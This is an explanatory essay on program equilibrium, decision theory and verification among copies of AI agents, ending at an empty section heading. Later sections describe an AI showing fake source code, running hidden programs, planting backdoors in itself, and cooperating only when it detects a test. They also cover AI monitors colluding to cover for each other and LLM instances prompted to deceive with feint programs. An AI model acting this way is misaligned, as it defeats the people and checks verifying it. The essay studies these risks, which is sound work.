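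Evidential decision theory has trouble telling useful correlations from useless ones. In the standard example, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The theory seems to recommend not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining doesn't prevent cancer. Some versions of the theory avoid this result. Similarly, a copy might send a true clue because copies that lie tend to come from a faulty batch that crashes early, even though telling the truth won't prevent a crash. The theory also can't evaluate an action that the agent is certain it won't take, because probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. An agent that can read its own code might well be certain that it won't take some actions.

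Under functional decision theory, A has to imagine its function giving a different output from the one it logically must give. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and say that working out which things depend on which functions is perhaps their theory's largest open problem. Choosing a policy instead of an action doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) observes that, in an ordinary causal model, A's policy has no more influence on B's policy than A's action has on B's action. The twins cooperate only if the model also includes logical dependence. It is at least clear what that dependence should be for exact copies with the same input, but it is much less clear for agents that merely resemble each other.

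Hofstadter's superrationality is easier to defend for copies than for people. Human players have little reason to think that strangers reason exactly as they do, whereas copies with the same input do so by construction. His argument can't help copies that need to choose different rooms, though, because it considers only outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice.

### Taking turns and having different temptations

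Agents usually send messages in turn. Suppose B goes first, and A has already found its object with the help of B's clue. A knows that B told the truth, so its own choice is no longer evidence about B's. Under both evidential and causal decision theory, A should lie and get 3 instead of 2. B can predict this from its own code, so it has no reason to start with a true clue.

Functional decision theory can still recommend telling the truth here. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a traveller dying in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 in the city. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy. An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory won't pay once it is safe, so it can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves it behind. An agent that follows functional decision theory pays, because the driver's prediction depended on what its decision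 function would do. For the same reason, A would return a true clue if B had sent one only because B predicted a true clue in return.

The copies hold different clues, so their inputs differ even when they write at the same moment. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, an agent chooses its function's output for its own observations, and a sibling with other observations is computing a different output. But the rule "send a true clue, whatever the clue is" covers both copies, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of the theory that chooses such rules.

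But the best rule may include some lies. Suppose each copy has a one-in-ten chance of being able to gain 5 points from a lie instead of 1, and its sibling can't see when this happens. If both always tell the truth, each gets 2 points. If both lie only when a lie would gain them 5, each averages 1.8 points from its sibling's clues and 0.5 from its own lies, for a total of 2.3. Both copies expect to do better under the second rule, and they still have reason to act on each other's clues because nine in ten are true. With these payoffs, the best rule allows any lie that gains the speaker more than the 2 points the hearer loses.

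An agent that decides only after seeing its input may be even less truthful. If A faces the special temptation and B probably doesn't, A has less reason to think that B will make the same choice. This lowers *q*, which weakens the case for telling the truth.

### Honesty or a substitute for it

Whether the truthful twins have an honesty disposition depends on what we hold fixed when we ask if lying would serve A's goal better. If we hold B's clue fixed, A would gain a point by lying but tells the truth anyway, which looks like honesty. But A expects to lose a point by lying, because B would lie too.

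I think inference from shared code is a substitute for an honesty disposition. Suppose a causal decision theorist replaces B, with the same payoffs and clues. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* points out that an agent that follows functional decision theory stops cooperating with such a partner, but an honest agent would still send a true clue. The twins would also stop being truthful if the temptation were large enough.

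Running the same code can partly substitute for honesty. Two exact copies facing the same temptation to lie can exchange true clues even when their goals conflict and neither can check what the other sends. This partly supports the claim that copies have no motive to lie in the exchanges they depend on. But the copies must follow a decision theory that takes their similarity into account, and the effect weakens as they diverge.

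### Honest messages that may not arrive

Some kinds of coordination are impossible however honest the copies are. In the *coordinated-attack problem*, which Jim Gray formulated in 1978, two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. They want the same thing and never lie. Even so, *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that any protocol guaranteeing that neither general attacks alone is one under which neither ever attacks.

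Suppose a protocol requires a certain number of messages to be delivered before the generals attack. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if that message didn't arrive. So the last message was unnecessary, and the same argument removes the one before it, until none are left. But without any message, the second general doesn't know about the plan.

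The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one of these levels of knowledge. Halpern and Moses show that a guaranteed joint attack requires all the levels, and that when messages can get lost, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages.

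Running the same code wouldn't help, because each general in the proof already follows a fixed protocol that the other knows. Neither can work out from the protocol whether the last messenger got through, which is a fact about the other's input.

This limit is harmless for most purposes. B can move the data once it knows that the disk is failing, which takes only one delivered message. Halpern and Moses add that, if messages usually arrive, a protocol can make it very likely that both generals attack if one does. Randomness helps even against an adversary who chooses which messages to destroy, if the adversary can't see the random numbers. An algorithm by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch keeps the chance of disagreement to 1 in *R* after *R* rounds of messages, or 1% after a hundred rounds. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) prove in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* that this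 is the best possible.

Designers can also give copies a good deal of common knowledge before they start. If the copies' code has them switch to a new file format at five o'clock, and they share a clock, they can switch together without exchanging messages. If copy A discovers at four o'clock that the new format corrupts files, it can tell copy B, but the discovery will never become common knowledge if the channel between them is unreliable.

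## How programs that read each other cooperate without promises

Copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate by inferring that they will choose alike, if their decision theory gives weight to this. Agents that can read each other's code can cooperate without being copies or following a special decision theory. Each agent chooses a program to act for it, and the program can make its cooperation depend on what the other program would do.

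People make conditional commitments too. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites sellers who commit to matching their competitors' prices, and legal contracts, in which each party's commitment depends on the other's. Contracts usually need courts to enforce them, whereas a computer carries out a program's commitment by running it.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) turned the idea into a game in which each player submits a program. Each program receives the text of the other, then both run and output an action. In a program equilibrium, neither player would gain by submitting a different program. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Each would most like to keep their own space closed while the other's is open. Two copies of an agent that draw on one pool of computing time are in a similar position.

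### Cooperating with an exact match

Tennenholtz's solution relies on a point he credits to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Both players submit the program "if the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect". According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), R. Preston McAfee described this program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, before Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz rediscovered it.

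Suppose A and B both submit the same program in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, and it cooperates if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects, and A gets 1 if its new program defects or 0 if it cooperates. A can't get the 3 points that a lone defector earns, because B's program cooperates only with an identical program, which would also cooperate. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning, because A's choice of program affects what B's program does.

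Because the programs compare texts rather than behaviour, one changed comment is enough to break the equilibrium, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Comments are notes for human readers, and the computer skips them. But if A's file has the comment "version 2" and B's doesn't, each program finds a mismatch, both defect, and each player gets 1. An extra space would have the same effect, as would writing one of the programs in another language. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but somebody would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

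Copies start with identical code, so this program works for them as long as the text they compare stays identical. If that text includes memory, they stop matching as soon as one of them reads something the other hasn't. A successor wouldn't match even at the start, because its code is different.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more robust program would base its action on what the other program does rather than on how its code is worded. It could run the other program and copy its action, but two programs that do this would call each other forever and never act.

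Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot, a program that uses proofs about the other program instead of running it. FairBot cooperates if there is a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can describe what programs do. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

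When two FairBots meet, both cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This outcome is harder to predict, because each cooperates only on proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen in a version of this case. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% wrongly predicted that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

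Let □P stand for "there is a proof of P", and let ⊢ mean that the axioms prove whatever follows. Löb's theorem is then:

If ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

Löb's theorem says that if the axioms prove that P is true if it has a proof, then they prove P itself. Critch illustrates how odd this is with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. The claim that the hypothesis is true if it has a proof seems safe to grant, but if the axioms could prove that claim, they would also prove the hypothesis, whether or not it was true. So the axioms can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof only when they prove the statement anyway. This also causes difficulties for an agent that wants to trust its successor's reasoning.

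Barasz and colleagues use the theorem to argue that two FairBots will cooperate with each other. Let P be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and Q the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The second FairBot cooperates if P has a proof, so □P → Q. In the same way, □Q → P. Both facts follow directly from the code.
2. So if P and Q both have proofs, both are true: (□P ∧ □Q) → (P ∧ Q).
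3. Anyone with a proof of "P and Q" can get a proof of each: □(P ∧ Q) → (□P ∧ □Q).
4. Combining these, □(P ∧ Q) → (P ∧ Q).
5. The axioms prove line 4, so by Löb's theorem they also prove P ∧ Q. Both FairBots therefore have the proof they need, and both cooperate.

The last line relies on Löb's theorem, and Critch and colleagues describe how the theorem works. Logicians can construct a sentence that refers to itself, in this case "If the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate". If the agents verify this sentence, they can also verify that they will cooperate, because the sentence implies it once they have verified it. Their programs make them cooperate whenever they verify that they will cooperate. So if the agents verify the sentence, they will cooperate. This conclusion is the sentence itself, so the reasoning proves the sentence. The agents can find this proof, so they cooperate.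 A single finite sentence that refers to itself replaces the endless chain of proofs about proofs that people expect.

FairBot isn't quite a program, because no procedure can always determine whether a statement has a proof. Critch fixed this with a version that checks every possible proof of up to *k* characters and defects if none proves that its opponent will cooperate. This version is now called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". To show that it still cooperates with itself, he proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose the axioms prove, for every *k*, that if P(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then P(*k*) is true. If *f* grows fast enough, the axioms prove P(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. Two DUPOCs therefore cooperate once both their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ, but defect if the limits are too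 low for them to find a proof of cooperation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues later confirmed the result using Lean 4, software that checks proofs mechanically.

Critch and colleagues also describe an easier route for exact copies, a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will cooperate". When two exact copies meet, both halves of that sentence describe the same computation, so the proof is trivial. This is close to Hofstadter's superrational argument, except that the program checks the similarity instead of assuming it.

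The time needed to search every string of up to *k* characters grows exponentially with *k*. Critch and colleagues reply that the search can run in any order, so designers can put the known proof first, and two DUPOCs would then cooperate in a fraction of a second. A more serious limitation is that DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

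### Why trusting programs do worse

Critch and colleagues also consider CUPOD, which means "cooperate unless proof of defection". It is more trusting than DUPOC, which defects unless it finds proof of cooperation, but two CUPODs defect against each other if *k* is large. The argument is the same as before, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. Oesterheld explained to Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that the two actions are just labels in the logic, so a pair of such programs takes whichever action they try to prove. A designer who wants cooperation should therefore have the program look for a proof of cooperation.

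Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, though they guessed the answer. Duclaux and colleagues settled it for their own proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DUPOC into CUPOD, and turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since no program can exploit DUPOC, CUPOD must be the one that cooperates. With the standard payoffs, CUPOD gets 0 and DUPOC gets 3.

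Unconditional cooperation is risky as well. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste because FairBot could have scored 3 points instead of 2 by defecting. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it, leaving it with 0 points. PrudentBot still cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

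Sending a true clue is a form of cooperation in the game where two copies swap clues, so an agent that always sent true clues would do well with partners like FairBot and badly with partners like PrudentBot. Among self-regarding agents that read each other's code, an unconditional honesty disposition could be harmful as well as unnecessary.

### Cooperating by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) presents a way for programs to simulate each other without looping forever. With a small probability ε, a program cooperates without simulating the other. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the simulated action.

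When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level, the program has a probability ε of cooperating without simulating anything, so the chain eventually ends. With ε at 0.1, the chain contains nine simulations on average. The program at the end cooperates and each program above it copies the one below, so both players cooperate every time. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

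To see whether this is an equilibrium, it helps to split up the standard payoffs. Each player gets 2 points if its partner cooperates, plus 1 point if it defects itself. Suppose that B submits Oesterheld's program and A submits a program that always defects. B's program cooperates with probability ε, which gives A 3 points. The rest of the time it sees A's program defect in the simulation and defects too, which gives A 1 point. A's average is

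3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

Cooperating would have earned A 2 points, so A gains nothing by always defecting as long as 1 + 2ε is at most 2, that is, ε is at most 1/2.

A might also try defecting only some of the time. If A's program cooperates with probability *p*, B's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. A then earns

2[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2ε + *p*(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, A's expected payoff increases with *p*, so A does best by always cooperating. If ε is exactly 1/2, A's expected payoff is 2 points whichever program it uses. Oesterheld's later paper gives a limit of 2/3 because, in its version of the game, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and a lone defector gets 4.

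Unlike the proof-based programs, this one can lose a little to a defector, because it cooperates with probability ε without checking its partner. Setting ε close to zero reduces the loss but makes the chain of simulations longer. The main advantage is that the program can run its partner without analyzing it, so the partner could in principle be a neural network.

The table compares the programs, assuming the proof-based ones have large enough limits. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the program on the left.

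| Program | Against itself | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| DUPOC | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| CUPOD | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Oesterheld's program | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1 − ε, 1 + 2ε |

Agents that use different methods can also cooperate. Oesterheld (2022) proves that DUPOC, his simulation program and a slightly modified PrudentBot cooperate in every pairing if ε isn't too large, whereas the exact-match program cooperates with none of them. So an agent and its successor could cooperate even if one relied on proofs and the other on simulations.

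### Three or more players

If three players use Oesterheld's program, each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is below 1/2, that average is more than one, and the simulations can multiply without end.

A program could choose one of the other players at random and simulate only that one. Cooper and colleagues give an example where this fails. Players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 points or take 8 points for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing or move 3 points from one of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 are both generous and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If player 2 alone turns selfish, it gets 11. Player 1 can cut this to 8 by moving 3 points to player 3, but 8 is still more than 6. Player 2 ends up worse off only if player 3 also turns selfish, which, together with player 1's move, leaves player 2 with 5.

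Now suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it act selfishly. Player 2 may have been selfish first, or it may be punishing player 3 for being selfish first. Player 1 can't tell which, and if it punishes the wrong player, the one that was selfish first still gets 11.

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. A program uses the sequence to determine how many imaginary rounds came before. If there were none, it acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates every player in each earlier round, giving them the same sequence with the beginning cut off, so that they count fewer rounds than it did. The count keeps falling, so the simulations have to stop. The program also gets a full history of what each player did, so it can see who was selfish first.

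Copies could get shared random numbers by starting their generators from the same seed. Sharing a seed was a handicap when two copies had to pick different rooms, but here it gives them what they need. Cooper and colleagues show that, without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can't always reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact-match programs can. They can when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in this example and the standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

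### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce an outcome if and only if the outcome meets two conditions. The players must be able to produce it by choosing their actions independently, at random if necessary. Each player must also get at least the payoff it could guarantee itself if all the others tried to keep that payoff as low as possible. This result is known as a *folk theorem*, after similar results about repeated games.

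The proof extends the exact-match program to any number of players. Each player's program compares the other programs' texts with its own and plays its assigned part if they all match. If one player's text differs, the other programs punish that player as severely as possible. In a repeated game, the threat of punishment in later rounds can deter players from deviating, and here the threat works in a single round.

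In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always guarantee itself 1 point by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives both players more than that, but so do many worse outcomes. Oesterheld mentioned one to Filan in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the standard payoffs, the first player gets 1.2 and the second gets 2.4. The first player accepts this because if it submitted any other program, the second player's program would always defect, leaving the first with at most 1. Duclaux and colleagues point out that mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching programs when the other's always defects. Reading each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but not certain, and the agents still have to settle on one equilibrium.

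Copies have an advantage because whoever writes their code can choose the equilibrium for all of them at once. Copies that write their own programs while running will have to talk to agree on one. Suppose B tells A, "I will submit the exact-match program, so please do the same." B has nothing to gain by lying, because if it submits a program that always defects, A's program will detect the mismatch and defect too, and B will get 1 instead of 2. B's message therefore resembles an announcement about which server to use more than it resembles "I will cooperate", which was worthless in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

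The situation changes when the agents want different equilibria. A self-regarding copy might bluff that it will only submit a program that gives it 2.4, and its partner might give in. The partner could insist on seeing the program first, but then each copy would want to commit first. Copies with a shared goal don't have this problem, because they rank the equilibria the same way.

An equilibrium that suits the players may also be bad for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation as a model of collusion, in which AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work cover for each other instead. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs that learned more about each other could sustain more cooperation, and simulated populations of programs evolved towards more cooperation.

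### Language models that write and read the programs

Until recently, people studied these games only on paper or with handwritten programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read and write such programs.

For the reading test, the researchers took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. Each model read the programs and predicted whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84.2% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognizing familiar names. Weaker models depended heavily on reasoning step by step. Mistral Small was right 40.2% of the time when it answered directly, which is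 worse than guessing, and 79.7% when it reasoned first. Models were also less accurate on programs that act at random.

Newer models would probably do better, but the test was also easier than what program equilibrium requires. An opponent that always cooperates is about the simplest possible. FairBot has to establish what a program will do against FairBot, which is itself reading that program.

For the writing test, instances of the model Kimi K2 played each other in pairs. In each of ten stages, both instances wrote a Python program, and the two programs then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program could read its opponent's code while running. Each instance could also study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers ran every pairing ten times. They told some instances simply to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting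 anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The instances also played the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and can pick up each other's coins.

The instances told to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents. In general, every type earned the most when paired with the cooperative type, which lost only a moderate amount to the others. According to classifications by another language model, GPT-4o, the deceptive instances attempted exploitation most often, and only they made much use of feints, programs designed mainly to mislead the opponent.

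These players had the same parameters and differed only in their instructions and what they had seen. Neither running the same model nor being able to read each other's code made them cooperate. The feints also show that an agent can write readable code to deceive its reader.

The cooperation that did occur is weak evidence for program equilibrium, because it may not have depended on reading code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which uses only the opponent's last move. A single-round game would have been a better test, since it has no earlier move for tit for tat to copy.

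Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to simulate evolution, with more successful types becoming more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of the cooperative type was stable, but so was a population of the deceptive type. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximizers took over from every starting point. The first result fits the folk theorem, which allows a game to have both good and bad equilibria.

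Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, independently had language models write programs in response to an opponent's code. Concerned that one agent can't make sense of another's neural network, they have agents act through ordinary source code. The model writes the best reply it can, then revises it using the score from play and the results of software tests. They report that the method solves several standard coordination games and a cooperative foraging task on a grid. The results suggest that models can use each other's code to coordinate, but they are less informative about what happens when one side would gain by cheating.

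### Promises about actions and reports about the world

When B can read the program that will act for A, B doesn't need A's promise to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that AIs could make deals only with partners whose reasoning shows that they will keep their side of the deal, and FairBot is a mathematical model of such an agent. This assumes that B sees the whole program and that A actually runs it, which may be hard to ensure.

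Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that have inspected each other thoroughly. Each has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. They sign a document predicting that both will cooperate, and the prediction comes true because both can read it and see that it will come true. The document isn't a contract and adds no means of enforcement.

Once DUPOC has proved that its partner will cooperate, it cooperates and gets 2 points, although defecting would get it 3. One could object that the programs therefore have something like a sense of honour written into them, and Critch and colleagues say that most of the work of reaching cooperation lies in adopting policies of this kind. But an agent that cares only about its own score can still choose DUPOC, because its partner reads the code and would respond to a change. If the partner couldn't read the code, the agent would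 do better to submit a program that always defects, whereas an honesty disposition is supposed to hold even then.

Inspecting an agent's program can replace promises and honour when the question is what the agent will do. Reports are harder to verify because they also depend on what the agent has seen. Suppose agent A tells agent B that a disk is failing. B may be able to prove that A's program sends "failing" only if its check of the disk gave that result. B is then relying on a rule of truthful reporting in A's code, but it has verified the rule instead of taking it on trust. The proof only connects A's message to the data that A's program received, so B would still have to find out whether that data came from the disk.

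## What reading the code leaves unverified

FairBot and similar programs are given a correct copy of their opponent's code. An agent in the real world has to obtain that copy, and having it may not be enough. Suppose B has A's code and has proved that the code sends "failing" only when A's check of the disk gave that result. To believe the message, B also has to know that A is running this code, that no other program on A's machine is interfering with it, that the proof holds for A's neural network, that A's check read the real disk, and that nobody has changed A since.

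### Whether the code shown is the code running

*Proof of Collusion*, a speculative online post about how AIs could use cryptography to cooperate, includes an example from Nisan Stiennon. An AI writes DUPOC, a program that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, and shows it to you as its own source code. You check the code and cooperate. Everything you proved about DUPOC is true, but the AI is running a different program, which defects.

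The usual remedy is attestation. In a common form, a processor loads a program into a protected area of memory and computes its *hash*, a short fingerprint that is practically certain to change if anyone alters the program. The processor then signs a message containing the hash and a random number supplied by B, using a secret key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. B checks the signature, and the random number prevents A from reusing an old message. Stiennon suggests combining these protected areas with checks on the start-up software, audits of chip factories and proofs about the chips' designs.

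The signature can't be trusted if someone has stolen the key. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to record the traffic. They extracted keys from Intel and AMD processors, including, in some cases, the attestation keys of fully updated machines with trusted status (The Hacker News, 2025). An attacker could use these keys to run AI workloads on Nvidia chips without the usual protections. Two similar attacks on an older type of memory had appeared weeks earlier.

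TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, according to SecurityWeek. An AI agent seldom has that access, so attestation may still protect B against a sibling that tries to deceive it, though it protects B less against whoever owns the machines.

In a proof of computation, A attaches to its message a mathematical proof that a particular program produced the message from some input. This doesn't depend on a chip's secrets. *Proof of Collusion* suggests using probabilistically checkable proofs, which let B check a few random bits and be highly confident that the whole proof is correct. Most of the extra computing falls to A, since proving what a large neural network did takes far more computing than running it.

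Copies have an advantage here because each can hold a reference version of the parameters. A stranger who receives a hash still has to find out what the hashed program does, whereas B can compare A's hash with the hash of its own parameters. A language model can't see its parameters as it runs, so other software would have to make the comparison. But A also has the reference version and could send the right hash while running something else, so the comparison is only useful if the hash comes from attestation. The hashes can also differ for harmless reasons, for example if one data centre stores the same parameters at lower precision.

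### Other code running out of sight

Evidence that A is running the agreed program doesn't rule out that A is also running another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma over a pool of computing time, A could run one program that takes only its fair share and a second that takes more.

Audit logs can reveal the second program, but only on machines that keep them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes a monitored facility that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form, and that discloses only what the parties agreed on beforehand. A commenter on Naci's online post about the design worried that when training uses several data centres, information sent between them could also go to unmonitored machines. The commenter suggested monitoring every authorized data centre and checking that the hash of data leaving one matches the hash of data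 arriving at another. This would catch data that left one authorized site but didn't reach another, but it wouldn't reveal a program already running somewhere else.

A more drastic remedy is to leave A no spare computing power for a second program. If A's machine can do 100 units of work a second and the agreed program needs 70, B can demand that A use the other 30 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. This works only if B knows what A's hardware can do. If A has found a way to run the agreed program with 50 units, it can solve the puzzles and still have 20 left. A copy of A can estimate how much work the program takes better than a stranger could, by running it on its own machine, but it is no better at finding out whether A has another machine elsewhere.

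### Parameters that nobody can read

The programs in the last section were a few lines long, but a language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, and *Proof of Collusion* describes formal verification of neural networks as underdeveloped. The post still calls it plausible that future AIs will be able to verify properties of their own parameters, though a reply predicts that this will be extremely hard. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) doubt that independently trained agents will understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate, because the commitments may be implicit in the parameters.

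Copies avoid part of this problem. B can run the shared parameters on an imagined input and see what comes out, without understanding why. If the parameters match, A also has no hidden rule that B lacks, so any difference in their behaviour must come from their inputs.

Testing is less reliable than proof, however. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if B sees only how A's program behaves on a set of test inputs, A can behave differently on every other input. Tests deter cheating only if A can't distinguish them from the actual game. Di Giovanni and Clifton therefore design their programs so that, when they simulate one another, none can detect how deep in the chain of simulations it is. A program that could detect that it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the actual game.

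Parameters may also contain a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off. *Proof of Collusion* warns that an AI could put backdoors into its own code that would be practically impossible to find. If the shared parameters contain one, matching hashes show that both copies have the same parameters but don't reveal the backdoor. B could test itself for weeks and still fail to predict what A does if A has received the triggering input and B's tests never included it.

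The post suggests that B could retrain A to remove any backdoors, using encryption so that B learns nothing sensitive about how A works. This is only theoretically possible at present. Retraining would also create a problem for copies, because A's parameters would no longer match the reference version.

### What the other instance has observed

B can't learn what A has seen by reading A's program or checking that their hashes match. If A spends the morning examining disks while B reads invoices, and nobody retrains them, their parameters still match at noon.

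Copies can partly get around this. B can load all of A's stored memory and run the shared parameters on it to draw its own conclusions from what A saw. B then doesn't need A's summary, but it still has to trust the memory file, which A or someone else could have edited.

Di Giovanni and Clifton ask what self-interested agents could achieve if they could prove what they know. In their games, a player can reveal its private information or withhold it but can't reveal anything false, whereas in most games with private information a player can claim anything.

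This rule is useful even when an agent withholds its evidence. Suppose again that the disk is sound and A wants B to clear it so that A can have the machine. If B knows that A has a reliable record of its check, and A says "failing" without showing the record, B can infer that the disk is sound. Withholding the evidence reveals that it is unfavourable, which economists call *unraveling*. This can break down if B isn't sure that A has a record, or if showing it is burdensome.

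Verification can also break down because the evidence reveals too much. In Di Giovanni and Clifton's example, Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of disputed territory without knowing how strong Country 2's army is. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn which of two places is the army's weak point. Country 1 would gain *z* from a surprise attack on the right place and lose a larger amount, *c*, from an attack on the wrong one. While Country 1 has to guess, an attack is worth (*z* − *c*)/2 on average, which is negative, so it doesn't attack. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out so that Country 1 still has to guess. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and a strong Country 2 goes to war.

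Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution is *conditional disclosure*. Each player submits a device that examines the other devices, then determines what to reveal to each player and how to act. If all the devices are the agreed ones, everyone reveals everything and acts as agreed. If one player submits a different device, the others still share information among themselves, but they withhold it from that player and punish them. Country 2 can then admit the inspectors on condition that Country 1's device rules out a surprise attack.

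They prove that such devices can produce any feasible outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without making another worse off. An earlier theorem by Forges, in which players couldn't prove what they knew, also required that the outcome leave nobody with a reason to lie, a condition that verifiable disclosure makes unnecessary.

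The devices in this proof cooperate only with the exact devices that the players agreed on. Di Giovanni and Clifton therefore also write a more flexible program, based on Oesterheld's simulation program. It reveals its information and cooperates if its checks show that the others would do the same. With a small probability ε, it does so without completing these checks. A player can gain by deviating, but at most about 2ε times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff if ε is 0.01.

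A's code may also reveal what A knows before A has agreed to disclose it. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for A's strategy separate from A's private information. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what their devices have decided to do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

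Di Giovanni and Clifton make the standard assumption in this field that whatever a player discloses is true. Their theorem therefore doesn't show how A could prove what it saw, which depends on the kind of observation.

| A's report | What A could show B | What B would still have to take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "This program has a bug on line 40" | The program | Little, if B can find the bug itself |
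| "The customer wants a refund" | A message with the customer's digital signature | That A isn't hiding a later message |
| "The disk is failing" | A recent signed reading from the disk's error counter | That the counter works |
| "I searched the files and found nothing" | An attested log of the search | That the log is complete and A searched in the right places |
| "The corridor was empty when I passed" | Nothing, if A kept no record | Everything |

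The easiest observations to prove are digital records that B can examine or that someone other than A has signed. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would let A prove that a signed record meets some condition. That would help with digital records that have the same problem as the inspection of the army. But no such technique can prove that a camera was pointing at a real corridor rather than a photograph of one, or recover an event that A saw but didn't record.

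### Changes after the check

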